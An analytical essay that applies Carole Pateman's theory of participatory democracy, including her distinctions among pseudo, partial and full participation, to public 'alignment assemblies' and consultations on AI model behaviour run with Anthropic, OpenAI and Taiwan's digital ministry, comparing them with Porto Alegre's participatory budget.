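# Carole Pateman's participatory democracy and public participation in AI

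## What Pateman argued in 1970

Participatory AI refers to efforts to involve users, affected people or the wider public in designing or governing AI systems. A company that asks a thousand people how its model should behave can say that the public participated, whether it binds itself to follow their answer or does as it likes. Those people have power over the decision only if the company is bound by their answer.

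Carole Pateman, a British political theorist, ran into the same trouble with factories in the 1960s. Her book *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) became one of the main statements of participatory democracy, the view that people should share directly in decisions that govern their lives, at work and in their communities as well as in the state. She told the political scientist Graham Smith in a published conversation, *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory* (2019), that the book began as an Oxford thesis for a lower research degree. Her supervisor told her to send the thesis to a publisher and to expand it into a doctorate. The doctorate, *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy* (1970), makes the same case at greater length. It is about voters and workers, so judging an AI project by her definitions means extending them.

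### The theory she attacked

Her opponents started from the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1943), he defined democracy as a method for choosing who decides, in which leaders compete for votes and the winners get the power. Voters choose among competing politicians roughly as shoppers choose among firms, and they leave the winners alone between elections. Schumpeter disapproved even of "bombarding" a representative with letters, because he saw it as an attempt to control someone whose job was to lead. Pateman points out that he also did not think the method needed universal suffrage, and would have accepted property, race or religion as a qualification for voting.

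Later theorists dropped that last part and kept the rest. Robert Dahl described modern democracies as "polyarchies", where many minorities rule by competing with one another. In his account, ordinary people control their leaders because they can switch to a rival, and because organised groups can make themselves heard between elections. Giovanni Sartori gave ordinary people a smaller role. He wrote that the average voter "does not act, he reacts", and thought a more active public might lead straight to autocracy. Sartori did at least ask why so many people take no interest in politics. He answered that it is "nobody's fault in particular" and that theorists should stop looking for someone to blame.

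Others argued that apathy helped democracy. Bernard Berelson's surveys of voters in the town of Elmira showed that most people voted but few stayed interested in politics. Because the system survived anyway, he concluded that uninterested people helped it, since their loose loyalties made it flexible. Dahl argued that a surge of participation might weaken the agreement that democracy depends on, because researchers most often found authoritarian attitudes in the least active groups. In *The Civic Culture* (1963), a survey of five countries, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba praised a balance in which the citizen is active but not too active, and influential but deferential.

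### Her reply

Pateman thought these writers should have gone on to explain apathy. People who stay out of politics tend to be working class, to score low on political efficacy (the sense that taking part in politics can make a difference), and to score high on tests of authoritarian attitudes. She called this cluster the "non-participation syndrome". If apathy follows class lines, something probably produces it, and calling it "nobody's fault" does not explain it. She also pointed out that Almond and Verba's reasoning was circular. They took Britain and the United States as their models of stable democracy, then concluded that British and American attitudes were the right ones for it.

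The same writers claimed to be correcting a single "classical theory" that expected too much of citizens. Pateman calls this theory a myth because the earlier theorists disagreed about the purpose of participation. Jeremy Bentham and James Mill already held the narrow view that people participate to protect themselves against bad rulers. Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Stuart Mill wanted participation for its effect on the participants.

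Pateman draws on Rousseau to explain how participation educates citizens. In *The Social Contract*, citizens make the laws together and are equal enough in property that no one can buy anyone else. Someone who wants a private advantage needs the votes of the people it would disadvantage, who have no reason to agree, so only proposals that share benefits and burdens equally pass. Having to look for such proposals teaches each citizen to consider other people's interests as well as his own, so participation develops the qualities that citizens need to participate. Rousseau also expected participation to make collective decisions easier to accept and to strengthen the feeling of belonging.

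Mill applied the idea to a large modern state. He thought that a political act performed only once every few years does little to develop a person's mind. People learn self-government by practising it on a small scale, in local bodies, just as they learn to swim by swimming. Pateman thinks Mill then backed away from this argument. He proposed extra votes for the educated, and by "participation" he often meant no more than discussion. She doubts that people can learn what Rousseau wanted them to learn if the voting rules label them as inferior and they cannot be sure of blocking a policy that hurts them.

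Pateman takes her focus on the workplace from G. D. H. Cole, an English socialist of the early twentieth century. Cole argued that millions of people with the vote had so little power because their jobs trained them in "subservience" all day. Under his scheme, guild socialism, workers would run their own workshops and elect representatives to regional and national bodies. Similar bodies would represent consumers and localities.

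In Pateman's own theory, people form their political attitudes inside the authority structures they know best, meaning the arrangements that settle who may decide what in an organisation or a state. Almond and Verba agreed with her on this point. A job takes up much of most adults' time and provides their income, and in the ordinary firm employees are permanent subordinates who practise carrying out other people's decisions every day. Pateman argued that if they shared in making those decisions, they would gain confidence, political skills and a wider view of public affairs.

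Pateman counts the firm as a political system because it has rulers, ways of enforcing their decisions, and effects well beyond the firm itself. Taking part in running it is therefore political participation in its own right, as well as training for politics elsewhere. In her conversation with Smith, she uses "participatory society" to mean a society whose members share in decisions in all the main areas of their lives. Such a society would still hold elections, and she concedes that in an electorate of thirty-five million, the citizen's national role would consist largely of choosing decision-makers. But she argues that people who regularly made decisions at work would judge the candidates better and care more about the result.

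### Three kinds of participation, two levels of decision

Management writers of the time used "participation" to mean almost anything. The book's chapter on the subject, *‘Participation’ and ‘democracy’ in industry* (1970), opens with Douglas McGregor, who used it to mean giving people chances to influence decisions that affect them. McGregor added that this influence "can vary from a little to a lot", but Pateman wanted to know who made the final decision.

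Pseudo-participation is discussion used to win acceptance for a decision that has already been made. Pateman took the idea from Verba, who had noticed it in experiments on styles of supervision, where the leader had a goal in mind and steered the group's discussion until the group endorsed it. For example, a foreman might settle on a new shift pattern and then call a meeting so that the workers will feel it is theirs. Pateman also does not count it as participation when a worker merely hears of a decision before it takes effect, or sits in a meeting without any influence on it.

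Partial participation is influence on a decision that another party has the final power to make. Her usual example is collective bargaining. The union may shift management's position on pay or safety, but the workers stay subordinates and management keeps its prerogative. (A union that can refuse to sign has more than influence, one might object. Pateman's answer would presumably be that British bargaining seldom touched the most important decisions.)

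Pateman defines full participation as decision-making in which every member of the deciding body has equal power over the outcome. Her best example comes from British coal mines, where some groups of forty to fifty men worked without a supervisor. They contracted to produce coal at a price per ton, moved between tasks as the work required, and divided the pay equally. The men made these decisions together, instead of one side deciding and the other trying to influence it.

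The miners controlled only their own work, however. So Pateman separates lower-level decisions about daily work from higher-level decisions about running the whole enterprise. Full participation at the higher level was very rare. She found one British example, the Rowan Engineering Company in Glasgow, a small factory that made storage heaters. Any employee could join its general council after three months, and each member had one vote. The council met every fortnight, settled all matters of policy, and elected the directors and the factory manager. At one meeting, a worker from the assembly department proposed halting production of a heater because customers were returning it. The sales engineer defended the design with a technical report. Those at the meeting attacked the report and eventually ordered an inquiry.

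Pateman also distinguishes influence from both power and participation. Influencing a decision means affecting what someone else decides, whereas having power over it means being able to settle it. She argues that writers who conflated the two could imagine nothing better than one side having greater influence on the other. Influence can also occur without participation. If managers leave a wage cut off their list of options because they fear the union, the union has influenced them even though no one from it was in the room.

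She separates participation from democracy for a similar reason. Those miners had full participation at the lower level, but their industry was not democratic. In a democratic firm, the whole workforce would at least be able to elect and remove managers. The industrial relations scholar Hugh Clegg had claimed that Britain already had industrial democracy because the unions acted as an opposition party to management's government. Pateman replied that it would be odd for a democrat to accept a government permanently in office.

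### What her evidence showed

Pateman's evidence that participation builds political efficacy comes largely from *The Civic Culture*, which drew quite different conclusions from the same data. People who said they had a voice in the family, at school or at work tended to score higher on efficacy, and the link was strongest for work. It held for both the more and the less educated, and people with a voice at home and at work scored higher than those with a voice only at home. But the workplace "participation" was slight. The survey asked whether employers consulted people about decisions on the job, and whether people felt free to protest and had ever done so. It also asked each person only once, so the link may exist because confident people spoke up more or found jobs where they could.

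Pateman also argues that researchers using these scores treated agreement with a statement such as "people like me don't have any say" as a fact about a person's psychology, when it might equally be an accurate description of their situation. A little more say on the shop floor could make a worker more confident without making the statement any less true. This is one reason she insists that workers also share in higher-level decisions.

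Pateman had good practical evidence at the lower level. The self-governing miners produced more than men under the conventional system, at low cost. At the Standard car works in Coventry in 1953, fifteen "gangs" organised work in the motor vehicle plant, and the whole tractor plant ran as a single gang. Bonuses depended on the gang's total output. The firm paid the highest wages in British industry and still sold at acceptable prices. Workers elsewhere said they wanted this sort of control.

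Higher-level participation went less well. Pateman looked at three British firms:

- Glacier Metal, with about 3,000 employees, had elected works councils that could change company policy only by unanimous vote. On paper that amounts to a veto, which sits awkwardly with her label of partial participation. In practice the board kept investment, dividends and senior appointments to itself, and the workers' representatives showed little interest in the annual accounts. The main effect, she concluded, was to make management's decisions look more legitimate.
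- The John Lewis Partnership, the department store group, gave its staff councils, a share of the profits and a good deal of information. About two-thirds of those whom researchers questioned showed no marked interest in its democratic institutions.
- Scott Bader, a plastic resin maker, went furthest. Members had one vote each in a general meeting that had to approve any investment over £10,000, and the top salary could not exceed seven times the lowest. Yet every factory worker in one study came out as a low participant or a non-participant.

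Similarly, 16% of blue-collar and 11% of white-collar employees in a Norwegian survey wanted to participate more in decisions about managing the whole enterprise.

This seems to count against a theory that expects people to take up the chance to govern themselves, and Pateman admits that the theory seems over-optimistic at first sight. She argues that all three firms had added councils without changing the shop floor, so nothing in the working day prepared anyone to use them. When Scott Bader's founder offered to hand over his family's shares, it was the factory workers who hesitated. One asked what on earth they would do, since only "the higher ups" knew who should sit on the board. Other researchers had found that employees with more influence over decisions also wanted more part in the company's affairs. Pateman's explanation is plausible, but it also protects the theory from contrary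 evidence, because any failure of participation in running a firm can be attributed to a lack of practice on the shop floor.

Yugoslavia offered something closer to a test, because its law provided for self-management at both levels. Elected workers' councils ran enterprises, and smaller units within them had their own councils. By the early 1960s more than a million people had served on these bodies, about a quarter of the industrial labour force. Minutes from seven enterprises over ten years showed councils giving more of their time to running the firm, a sign that members were learning. But ordinary workers often knew little about the system. When one researcher asked twenty-four people about their council's meeting, ten knew nothing of it. Directors and technical staff did most of the talking, and the councils rarely rejected their proposals. Skilled men held more than their share of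 the seats. Pateman had reason to blame these shortcomings on the Communist party, market reforms and a poorly educated workforce. She concluded that Yugoslavia neither confirmed nor refuted the theory. That is enough to answer the theorists who called industrial democracy impossible, but it falls well short of showing that industrial democracy would work.

### Does participation at work spill over into politics?

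Researchers now call this part of her argument the spillover thesis. Rybnikova (2022), in *Spillover effect of workplace democracy*, tabulated nineteen studies of it and found their results inconsistent.

The large surveys mostly support Pateman's view. *Learning about Democracy at Work* (Budd, Lamare and Timming, 2018) used European Social Survey data from 27 EU countries and found that people with more autonomy and more say at work were also more politically active, including through voting, party membership and signing petitions. A 2020 meta-analysis in Rybnikova's table also supports Pateman's view. But like *The Civic Culture*, this kind of survey can't establish whether such jobs make people more politically active or politically active people are more likely to get them.

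Panel surveys, which return to the same people over time, test the thesis better and give it less support. Per Adman's Swedish panel (2008) measured people's influence over working conditions, their part in workplace decisions, and their practice in skills such as preparing meetings. He found no significant long-term effect on political participation. A German panel gave partial support for the years 1985 to 2001, but the clearest link was with holding a supervisory post, which is not the kind of participation Cole had in mind. A Dutch survey of 2020 found that bosses who suppressed their employees' complaints led them to take part in politics, whereas Cole would have predicted servility.

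Pateman's thesis should hold best in worker-owned firms. Greenberg, Grunberg and Daniel (1996), in *Industrial Work and Political Participation*, compared democratic wood mills, including cooperatives, with conventional ones and found lower political participation in the democratic mills. Autonomy on the job was associated with more activity in community affairs, but not with voting or campaigning. Participation through representatives was associated with less of all three. The researchers concluded that the simple spillover model was incomplete rather than wrong, which seems too favorable to the model given these results.

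The most consistent results concern unions. Jirjahn (2025), in *Political Spillovers of Worker Representation*, reviews studies that found union members more likely to vote than non-members, including one of 32 countries and another of 29 European countries. A third study, with data from about 60 countries, found that members were also more likely to take part in a range of political activities. Germany allows a clearer comparison because some eligible workplaces have an elected works council and others do not. Jirjahn and Le (2022), in *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany*, found a positive association between these councils and workers' political behaviour. In their later estimates, councils were associated with a stronger interest in politics among men, but not significantly among women. The reason for these patterns remains unclear. Jirjahn considers whether a union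 that ignored its rank and file could produce the same results. He concludes that democracy at work plays some part on average, but notes that researchers often assume the mechanism without testing it.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Ownership, participation, and political behaviors* (Kim 2025) adds employee ownership to the thesis, while *Empowered for democracy* (2026) focuses on supervisory roles. Many of the surveys measure control over one's own job, which is lower-level participation. Pateman never expected that to change politics by itself, so she can fairly say that these surveys do not test her whole claim. The wood mill findings come closer to testing it, and they present the most serious challenge to it.

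### What she later found wrong with the book

Pateman's own criticism, made in her 1983 essay "Feminism and Democracy", was that theorists of participatory democracy, herself included, had looked only at the public world and left out marriage and the household. In a footnote to her thesis, she had deliberately excluded the family from her definition of a political system, on the ground that family decisions affect only the family's members. In another footnote, on the lack of interest at John Lewis, she noted that two-thirds of the staff were women and that women tend to participate less than men, but she did not pursue the point. She had objected when Sartori left class differences in participation unexplained in the same way, and the German finding about works councils suggests that the gap between men and women still needs explaining. She told Smith that if she wrote on the subject now,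 she would bring in feminism and the study of race.

She also said that the kind of employment she described "barely exists anymore". Many people now work part time or in gig jobs, and few work in factories like those in the book. This change most weakens the argument that workers can learn to govern themselves on the job. A mining crew could do so because the same men met every day and shared one task, but a courier who takes orders from an app has no crew. The complaint about authority holds up better. A larger share of Britain's population had jobs in 2018 than in 1970, and Pateman still called employment "a vast undemocratic area of life within democracies". She has kept asking who holds authority, and in 2012 she asked this about mini-publics (small groups of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report) and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide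 how part of a public budget is spent.

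## How an alignment assembly is run

The Collective Intelligence Project is an American nonprofit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in 2023. Its alignment assemblies gather public views to guide a decision about AI. In the best-documented cases, most participants voted on a website and never spoke to one another.

In its whitepaper, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that people who think about powerful technologies usually assume they must sacrifice safety, public participation or progress to get the other two. It wants research into better ways of making collective decisions, so that people don't have to assume this trade-off. Part of the research concerns "value elicitation", which means finding out what large groups want and combining their conflicting answers. The rest concerns how technology companies raise money and who governs them. The project suggests, for example,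 capping investors' returns, electing boards democratically, or giving a board seat to a collective process.

The web version of the whitepaper does not mention Pateman. Her interest in who holds authority is closer to the proposals about companies than to the assemblies, which grew out of the work on value elicitation.

### Choosing a question and a sponsor

Organisers first need a decision to influence and someone who can make it. The Collective Intelligence Project looks for a sponsor that will at least listen. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for the project's 2023 assembly, which meant joining a discussion with participants and responding to the final report. Without a sponsor, the results may not affect any decision. But a sponsor will probably want a question whose answers it can use, and that limits what the public gets to discuss.

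Siddarth defended some limits on practical grounds, saying that you can't ask people what evaluations they would design for models (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). Huang added that the public has specific worries, while experts know what can feasibly be tested.

The organisers of the OpenAI assembly wanted a list of risks that researchers could build tests for. They asked participants to finish a sentence about what they wanted to be sure of as companies and governments try to make AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants cared more about regulation and oversight than about any single risk, which a narrower question would have hidden. The recommendations therefore went well beyond tests.

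Anthropic's project, also in 2023, was about what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI* and note that it did not cover the company's organisation or governance.

### Recruiting and informing people

Organisers can recruit a sample that resembles the whole population or invite the people with most at stake. Anthropic's project took the first approach. A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not track race. The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But about two in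 five adults had not, so the filter could have biased the sample more than the researchers assumed.

In 2015, Taiwan had instead used open invitations for an online consultation on whether and how Uber should operate there. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider mix. Nearly 2,000 people took part. Open invitations bring in people who know the subject and have to live with the result, but they also let the keenest people dominate.

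A citizens' assembly would normally hear evidence next. Anthropic's participants instead got a page of instructions, frequently asked questions and sample statements. This kept the process quick and cheap enough for a thousand people, but participants judged abstract principles without seeing how a model might apply them. Huang and her colleagues later suggested showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate.

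Six of the OpenAI assembly's thousand participants got a chance to talk, at a roundtable with the company. One of them learned there, after he had already voted, that he could not teach a chatbot new traits by chatting with it, and he said he wished he hadn't "had to learn it just now".

### Collecting statements and votes

Anthropic's project used Polis, an open-source website that shows people short statements one at a time. Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that leaving out replies makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic. Participants also cannot answer an argument or ask what a statement means.

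The researchers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing principles. In pilots without such examples, people were confused about what to write. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicate, unintelligible, offensive or irrelevant statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Even after these cuts, the average participant voted on only about one statement in seven.

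The OpenAI assembly used a different tool, AllOurIdeas, in which participants see two statements side by side and choose which matters more. This works better for setting priorities, because Polis can show that nearly everyone agrees with two statements but not which one people would give up first. Participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements in that vote, and the organisers wrote the rest, but all of the top five came from participants. The moderators also removed a comment that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on it. That is a more political decision than removing a duplicate, since it excludes one possible answer.

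### How Polis combines the votes

Polis first works out which participants tend to vote alike. This step is meant to keep a large group from outvoting a small one every time, which could happen if Polis simply counted the votes for each statement.

Polis records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, Polis uses the average vote on that statement. People who voted fewer than seven times are left out. Polis then uses a statistical method called principal components analysis to place the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike sit close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that best separates them.

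In the Uber consultation, this produced one group in favour of Uber and one against. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and even taxi drivers tended to agree that Uber's arrival was a chance to improve transport in general. But the map's two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes, so people placed close together on it could still disagree about much.

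Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a given statement, using the formula (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, and make the estimate one half when there are no votes. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get what Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus".

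Suppose that 100 people fall into groups of 80 and 20, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 72 (73/82 = 0.89) | 4 (5/22 = 0.23) | 76% | 0.20 |
| Statement two | 56 (57/82 = 0.70) | 14 (15/22 = 0.68) | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement one is more popular overall, but most of the smaller group did not agree with it. Statement two has less support in the larger group but a clear majority in both groups, so it ranks higher. One more agreement raises the smaller group's estimate by 1/22 but the larger group's by only 1/82.

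*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* treats Anthropic's project as a step towards more democratic AI but calls it a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The formula lets a small group block a statement it dislikes, but does not help it add one that only its own members want. A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to identify them as a group. Disabled people, for example, might be scattered across all the groups.

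Other ways of combining votes would give different results. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus by whether at least one of the chosen statements satisfies every political group, and scores each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose one statement has 95% support in one group and 60% in another, while a second has 70% in both. Multiplying the two groups' support favours the first statement (0.57 against 0.49), but looking only at the less favourable group favours the second (70% against 60%). I can't see a neutral way to choose between these methods, since the choice depends on how much one group's enthusiasm should make up for another's doubts.

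### From votes to a trained model

Polis sorted Anthropic's participants into two groups. The paper reports 708 people in one and 386 in the other, which is 92 more than its stated total of 1,002 participants. The groups agreed on most statements, and the median group-aware consensus was 0.70.

The researchers kept the public's 95 highest-ranking ideas to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own list, partly because a list of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If Anthropic's list had been longer, the researchers would have included less popular ideas too.

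They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour.

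The wording matters because in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares possible replies against a "constitution" of written principles. The training then favours the replies that fit those principles better. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The public model and the model with Anthropic's constitution were about equally capable. They scored 72.3% and 72.4%, respectively, on a broad test of knowledge and language, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. It won about 53% of those comparisons, a margin that was barely statistically significant.

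The clearest difference was in social bias, which the public model showed less of in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. It also explained why the moon landing was real when the other model refused to answer. Its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans of every political leaning. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as one might expect from a model trained to be impartial.

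None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on principles from the public and that doing so changes the model's behaviour somewhat, but it is weaker evidence that the participants got the behaviour they asked for.

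The models in this experiment are long out of date, but the project led to one new principle for Claude 3, on respect for disability rights, according to the model card Anthropic released in March 2024. It is unclear whether the project also influenced the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

### What the other sponsors did

OpenAI received six recommendations from its assembly, including tests for overreliance on AI, data on how people use its models, and evidence that it enforces its usage policies. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work already under way, such as grants to ten teams working on democratic input. It promised to support research and partnerships in line with the recommendations but did not commit to any specific change.

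Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked how an "Ideathon" and government policy more broadly should respond to generative AI. The results were meant to "directly structure" the Ideathon and enter policy over the following year, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, which does not report what the ministry did. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, asked how it should respond when AI developers train on work under those licences. It published a full report on the assembly, but *Alignment Assemblies* does not mention any resulting decision.

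The Collective Intelligence Project's first projects with OpenAI and Anthropic consulted only Americans. It has since added a programme called Global Dialogues, whose results it publishes on its website. It now says it aims to bring global public input into both the development and evaluation of advanced models.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has since run a similar process itself on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It had already made some changes after pilot studies with about 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). In August 2025, it reported on another effort with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to read English.

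Each of these participants reviewed between five and twenty sensitive requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Ranking specific replies rather than writing general principles let people see what they were choosing between, which avoids one weakness of Anthropic's project. But OpenAI had picked the requests and produced the replies, so participants had less control over the subject.

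To compare people's views with its Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the document gave little guidance. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

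Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text clarifies that content for a broad audience is acceptable even if it concerns a particular politician or party. According to LLMBase, a site that covers AI models, participants also supported more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither. On political content, it cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, which someone ranking replies one at a time would have little reason to consider.

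OpenAI also used the same participants' answers to build a dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), of about 15,000 criteria for good and bad replies to 986 requests. Participants wrote some of these criteria and rated all of them. In a follow-up with 982 people, people preferred the reply that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers offer the dataset for studying disagreement and checking how models behave, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

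In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the document since 2024. This feedback includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as OpenAI's efforts to gather "democratic inputs", so it is unclear how many changes came from those efforts. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company gives final approval.

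## Judging alignment assemblies by Pateman's standards

Pateman wrote her definitions for factories, where it is fairly clear who the members are and what they might decide. Her 2011 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, which dealt partly with panels of citizens who advise governments, is a closer guide to alignment assemblies. In the published version, *Participatory Democracy Revisited* (2012), she disputed the common belief that deliberative democracy had absorbed participatory democracy.

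Deliberative democracy is the view that democratic decisions should rest on citizens giving one another reasons. Pateman agreed that every democracy needs deliberation, but she complained that deliberative democrats studied how well people talked inside specially convened forums and took the surrounding institutions for granted. In a 2018 conversation with Smith, she said that "better talk is good", then asked how far it could get in "the same old institutional structures".

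The assemblies with Anthropic and OpenAI also fall short of the deliberative standard, because almost all the participants voted on statements without being able to reply to them.

### What she made of mini-publics

Pateman was impressed by evidence that people in mini-publics welcomed the chance to take part and took their duties seriously. Given information and time to discuss it in mixed groups, they could understand complicated and sometimes technical questions and reach sensible conclusions, which they had to justify in a report. Anthropic's participants had no such preparation, so we can learn little from their answers about what an informed public could contribute on AI.

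One of Pateman's main examples was British Columbia. In 2004, the provincial government asked 160 people, chosen almost at random, to review the electoral system. They sat for eleven months, held hearings across the province, and recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. The government put this recommendation to a referendum, which gave the assembly unusual control over what the public voted on. But to pass, the proposal needed 60% of the vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. It narrowly missed in 2005 and lost heavily in 2009. Ontario voters rejected the proposal of a similar assembly of 103 people in 2007.

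By the time of the 2005 referendum, just over 40% of British Columbia's electorate knew nothing about the assembly or the voting system it proposed. None of the major parties endorsed the proposal, and newspapers mostly mentioned the referendum at the end of ordinary election stories.

Pateman thought that better publicity could fix this fairly easily. She worried more about how sponsors use citizens' juries, which are smaller panels of about 12 to 24 people. At worst, a jury is little more than a focus group, or it makes a policy the sponsor has already chosen look legitimate. Officials can also refuse to cooperate, as in Dublin, where the city manager's office boycotted a jury on a proposed waste incinerator.

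Pateman's most serious objection was that mini-publics disappear once they have reported. They never become a regular part of how a place is governed, and the same people hold power afterwards. She softened a little in 2018, calling it "very encouraging" when Smith told her that Irish assemblies had recommended changes on marriage equality and abortion that voters later approved.

### Porto Alegre

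Pateman preferred the participatory budget of Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about one and a half million people, where the Workers' Party won the municipal elections in 1988. Each year, residents of the city's 16 regions could go to open assemblies, vote on priorities for public works, and elect representatives to a regional forum. Each forum drew up a list for its region and elected two councillors to a city-wide council, which divided the investment money and set the rules for dividing it the following year.

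One estimate of turnout is just over 35,000 people a year from 2000 to 2003, but the World Bank put the peak at 17,000, in 2002. The bank also found that almost a fifth of the population had taken part at some point. Poorer residents participated more than the better off, although transport costs and lost earnings kept many of the very poorest away.

The participatory budget put about $400 million into projects between 1994 and 2004, and poor areas benefited. Pateman had better figures on such benefits for another Brazilian city, Belo Horizonte, where the most vulnerable regions had 34% of the population and received 57% of the money.

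Porto Alegre is an awkward model by her own definitions, though, because it was formally only partial participation. The mayor made the final decision, and residents debated only about 10% of the whole budget. In practice it amounted to more, because the city nearly always did what residents had chosen. Up to 2000, it completed an average of about 96% of the approved requests, according to Müller and Fedozzi (2024), in *Democratização e desdemocratização na metrópole de Porto Alegre*.

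This depended on money and on who was in office. The city ran into deficit in 2002, and the Workers' Party lost the 2004 election. The new mayor kept the participatory budget, as he had promised, but he moved it from the mayor's office to one of more than twenty departments and put more effort into a rival programme. Müller and Fedozzi report that 58% of the works chosen from 2005 to 2016 were never carried out. The participatory budget's share of city investment was 50% in 1995 and 8% in 2017. Among participants, satisfaction with the city's information and accounts fell from 81% in 1995 to 39% in 2015.

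In 2017, another mayor suspended the assemblies for the first time since 1989. They were meeting again by 2022, but that year the city spent just 0.47% of its investment money on their requests, despite a large surplus.

Things have since improved slightly. Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Proposta Orçamentária para 2025* reserved R$20 million for residents' requests, twice the reserve's first-year amount. That is about 2.3% of total investment, which was R$854 million according to budget slides from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council. In Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Plano Plurianual (PPA) 2026-2029*, the mayor describes the participatory budget as one of several channels for listening to the population. Listening is much less than what Pateman had admired. She visited Brazil in 2015 and came away thinking that participatory budgeting had probably peaked.

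She also described taking part as a right of Porto Alegre's citizens. But Brazilian participatory budgets, unlike many of the country's public policy councils, had no secure basis in law (Lefebvre 2024, *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre’s Participatory Budgeting*), so residents had this right only as long as the mayor respected it.

### Five questions for an alignment assembly

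Pateman's comparison suggests five questions to ask about an alignment assembly, although she never drew up a checklist and her address does not discuss AI. The table gives answers for three assemblies and for Porto Alegre in the 1990s, when its participatory budget worked best.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Taiwan's digital ministry | Porto Alegre in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which promised only to respond | The ministry | The mayor, but the city carried out nearly all requests |
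| Who sets the agenda? | Researchers chose the question, and participants added statements | Organisers chose the question, and participants' answers went beyond it | The ministry chose the question | Residents, mostly within the investment budget |
| Is taking part a right or an invitation? | An invitation to a screened sample | An invitation | An invitation | Open to every resident, but without secure legal protection |
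| Does the process recur? | One exercise in 2023 | One exercise in 2023, then consultations that OpenAI ran itself | No fixed cycle | Every year |
| Does it change the authority structure? | No | No | No | Yes, for investment, while the mayor supported it |

By Pateman's standards, Taiwan's assemblies look much like the companies', except that voters can remove the government the ministry belongs to, while people who dislike what Anthropic did with the public's answers have no similar vote over the company.

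An assembly whose sponsor keeps the final say is partial participation if it has some influence. Anthropic's project and OpenAI's later consultation on its Model Spec both qualify, since each led to at least one change. OpenAI's 2023 assembly is harder to classify. If its recommendations changed nothing, Pateman would not count it as participation at all. It would be pseudo-participation only if OpenAI also used it to win acceptance for decisions it had already made, and the company's written reply isn't enough to show that.

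### Equal votes and unequal power

People can be equals inside an assembly and still have no power over the model. Nobody in Anthropic's project got an extra vote for wealth or expertise, but Pateman's definition of full participation applies to members of the body that makes the decision. The self-governing miners decided how to do their own work, whereas the thousand people who voted on Polis only gave advice, though each had a roughly equal say in it.

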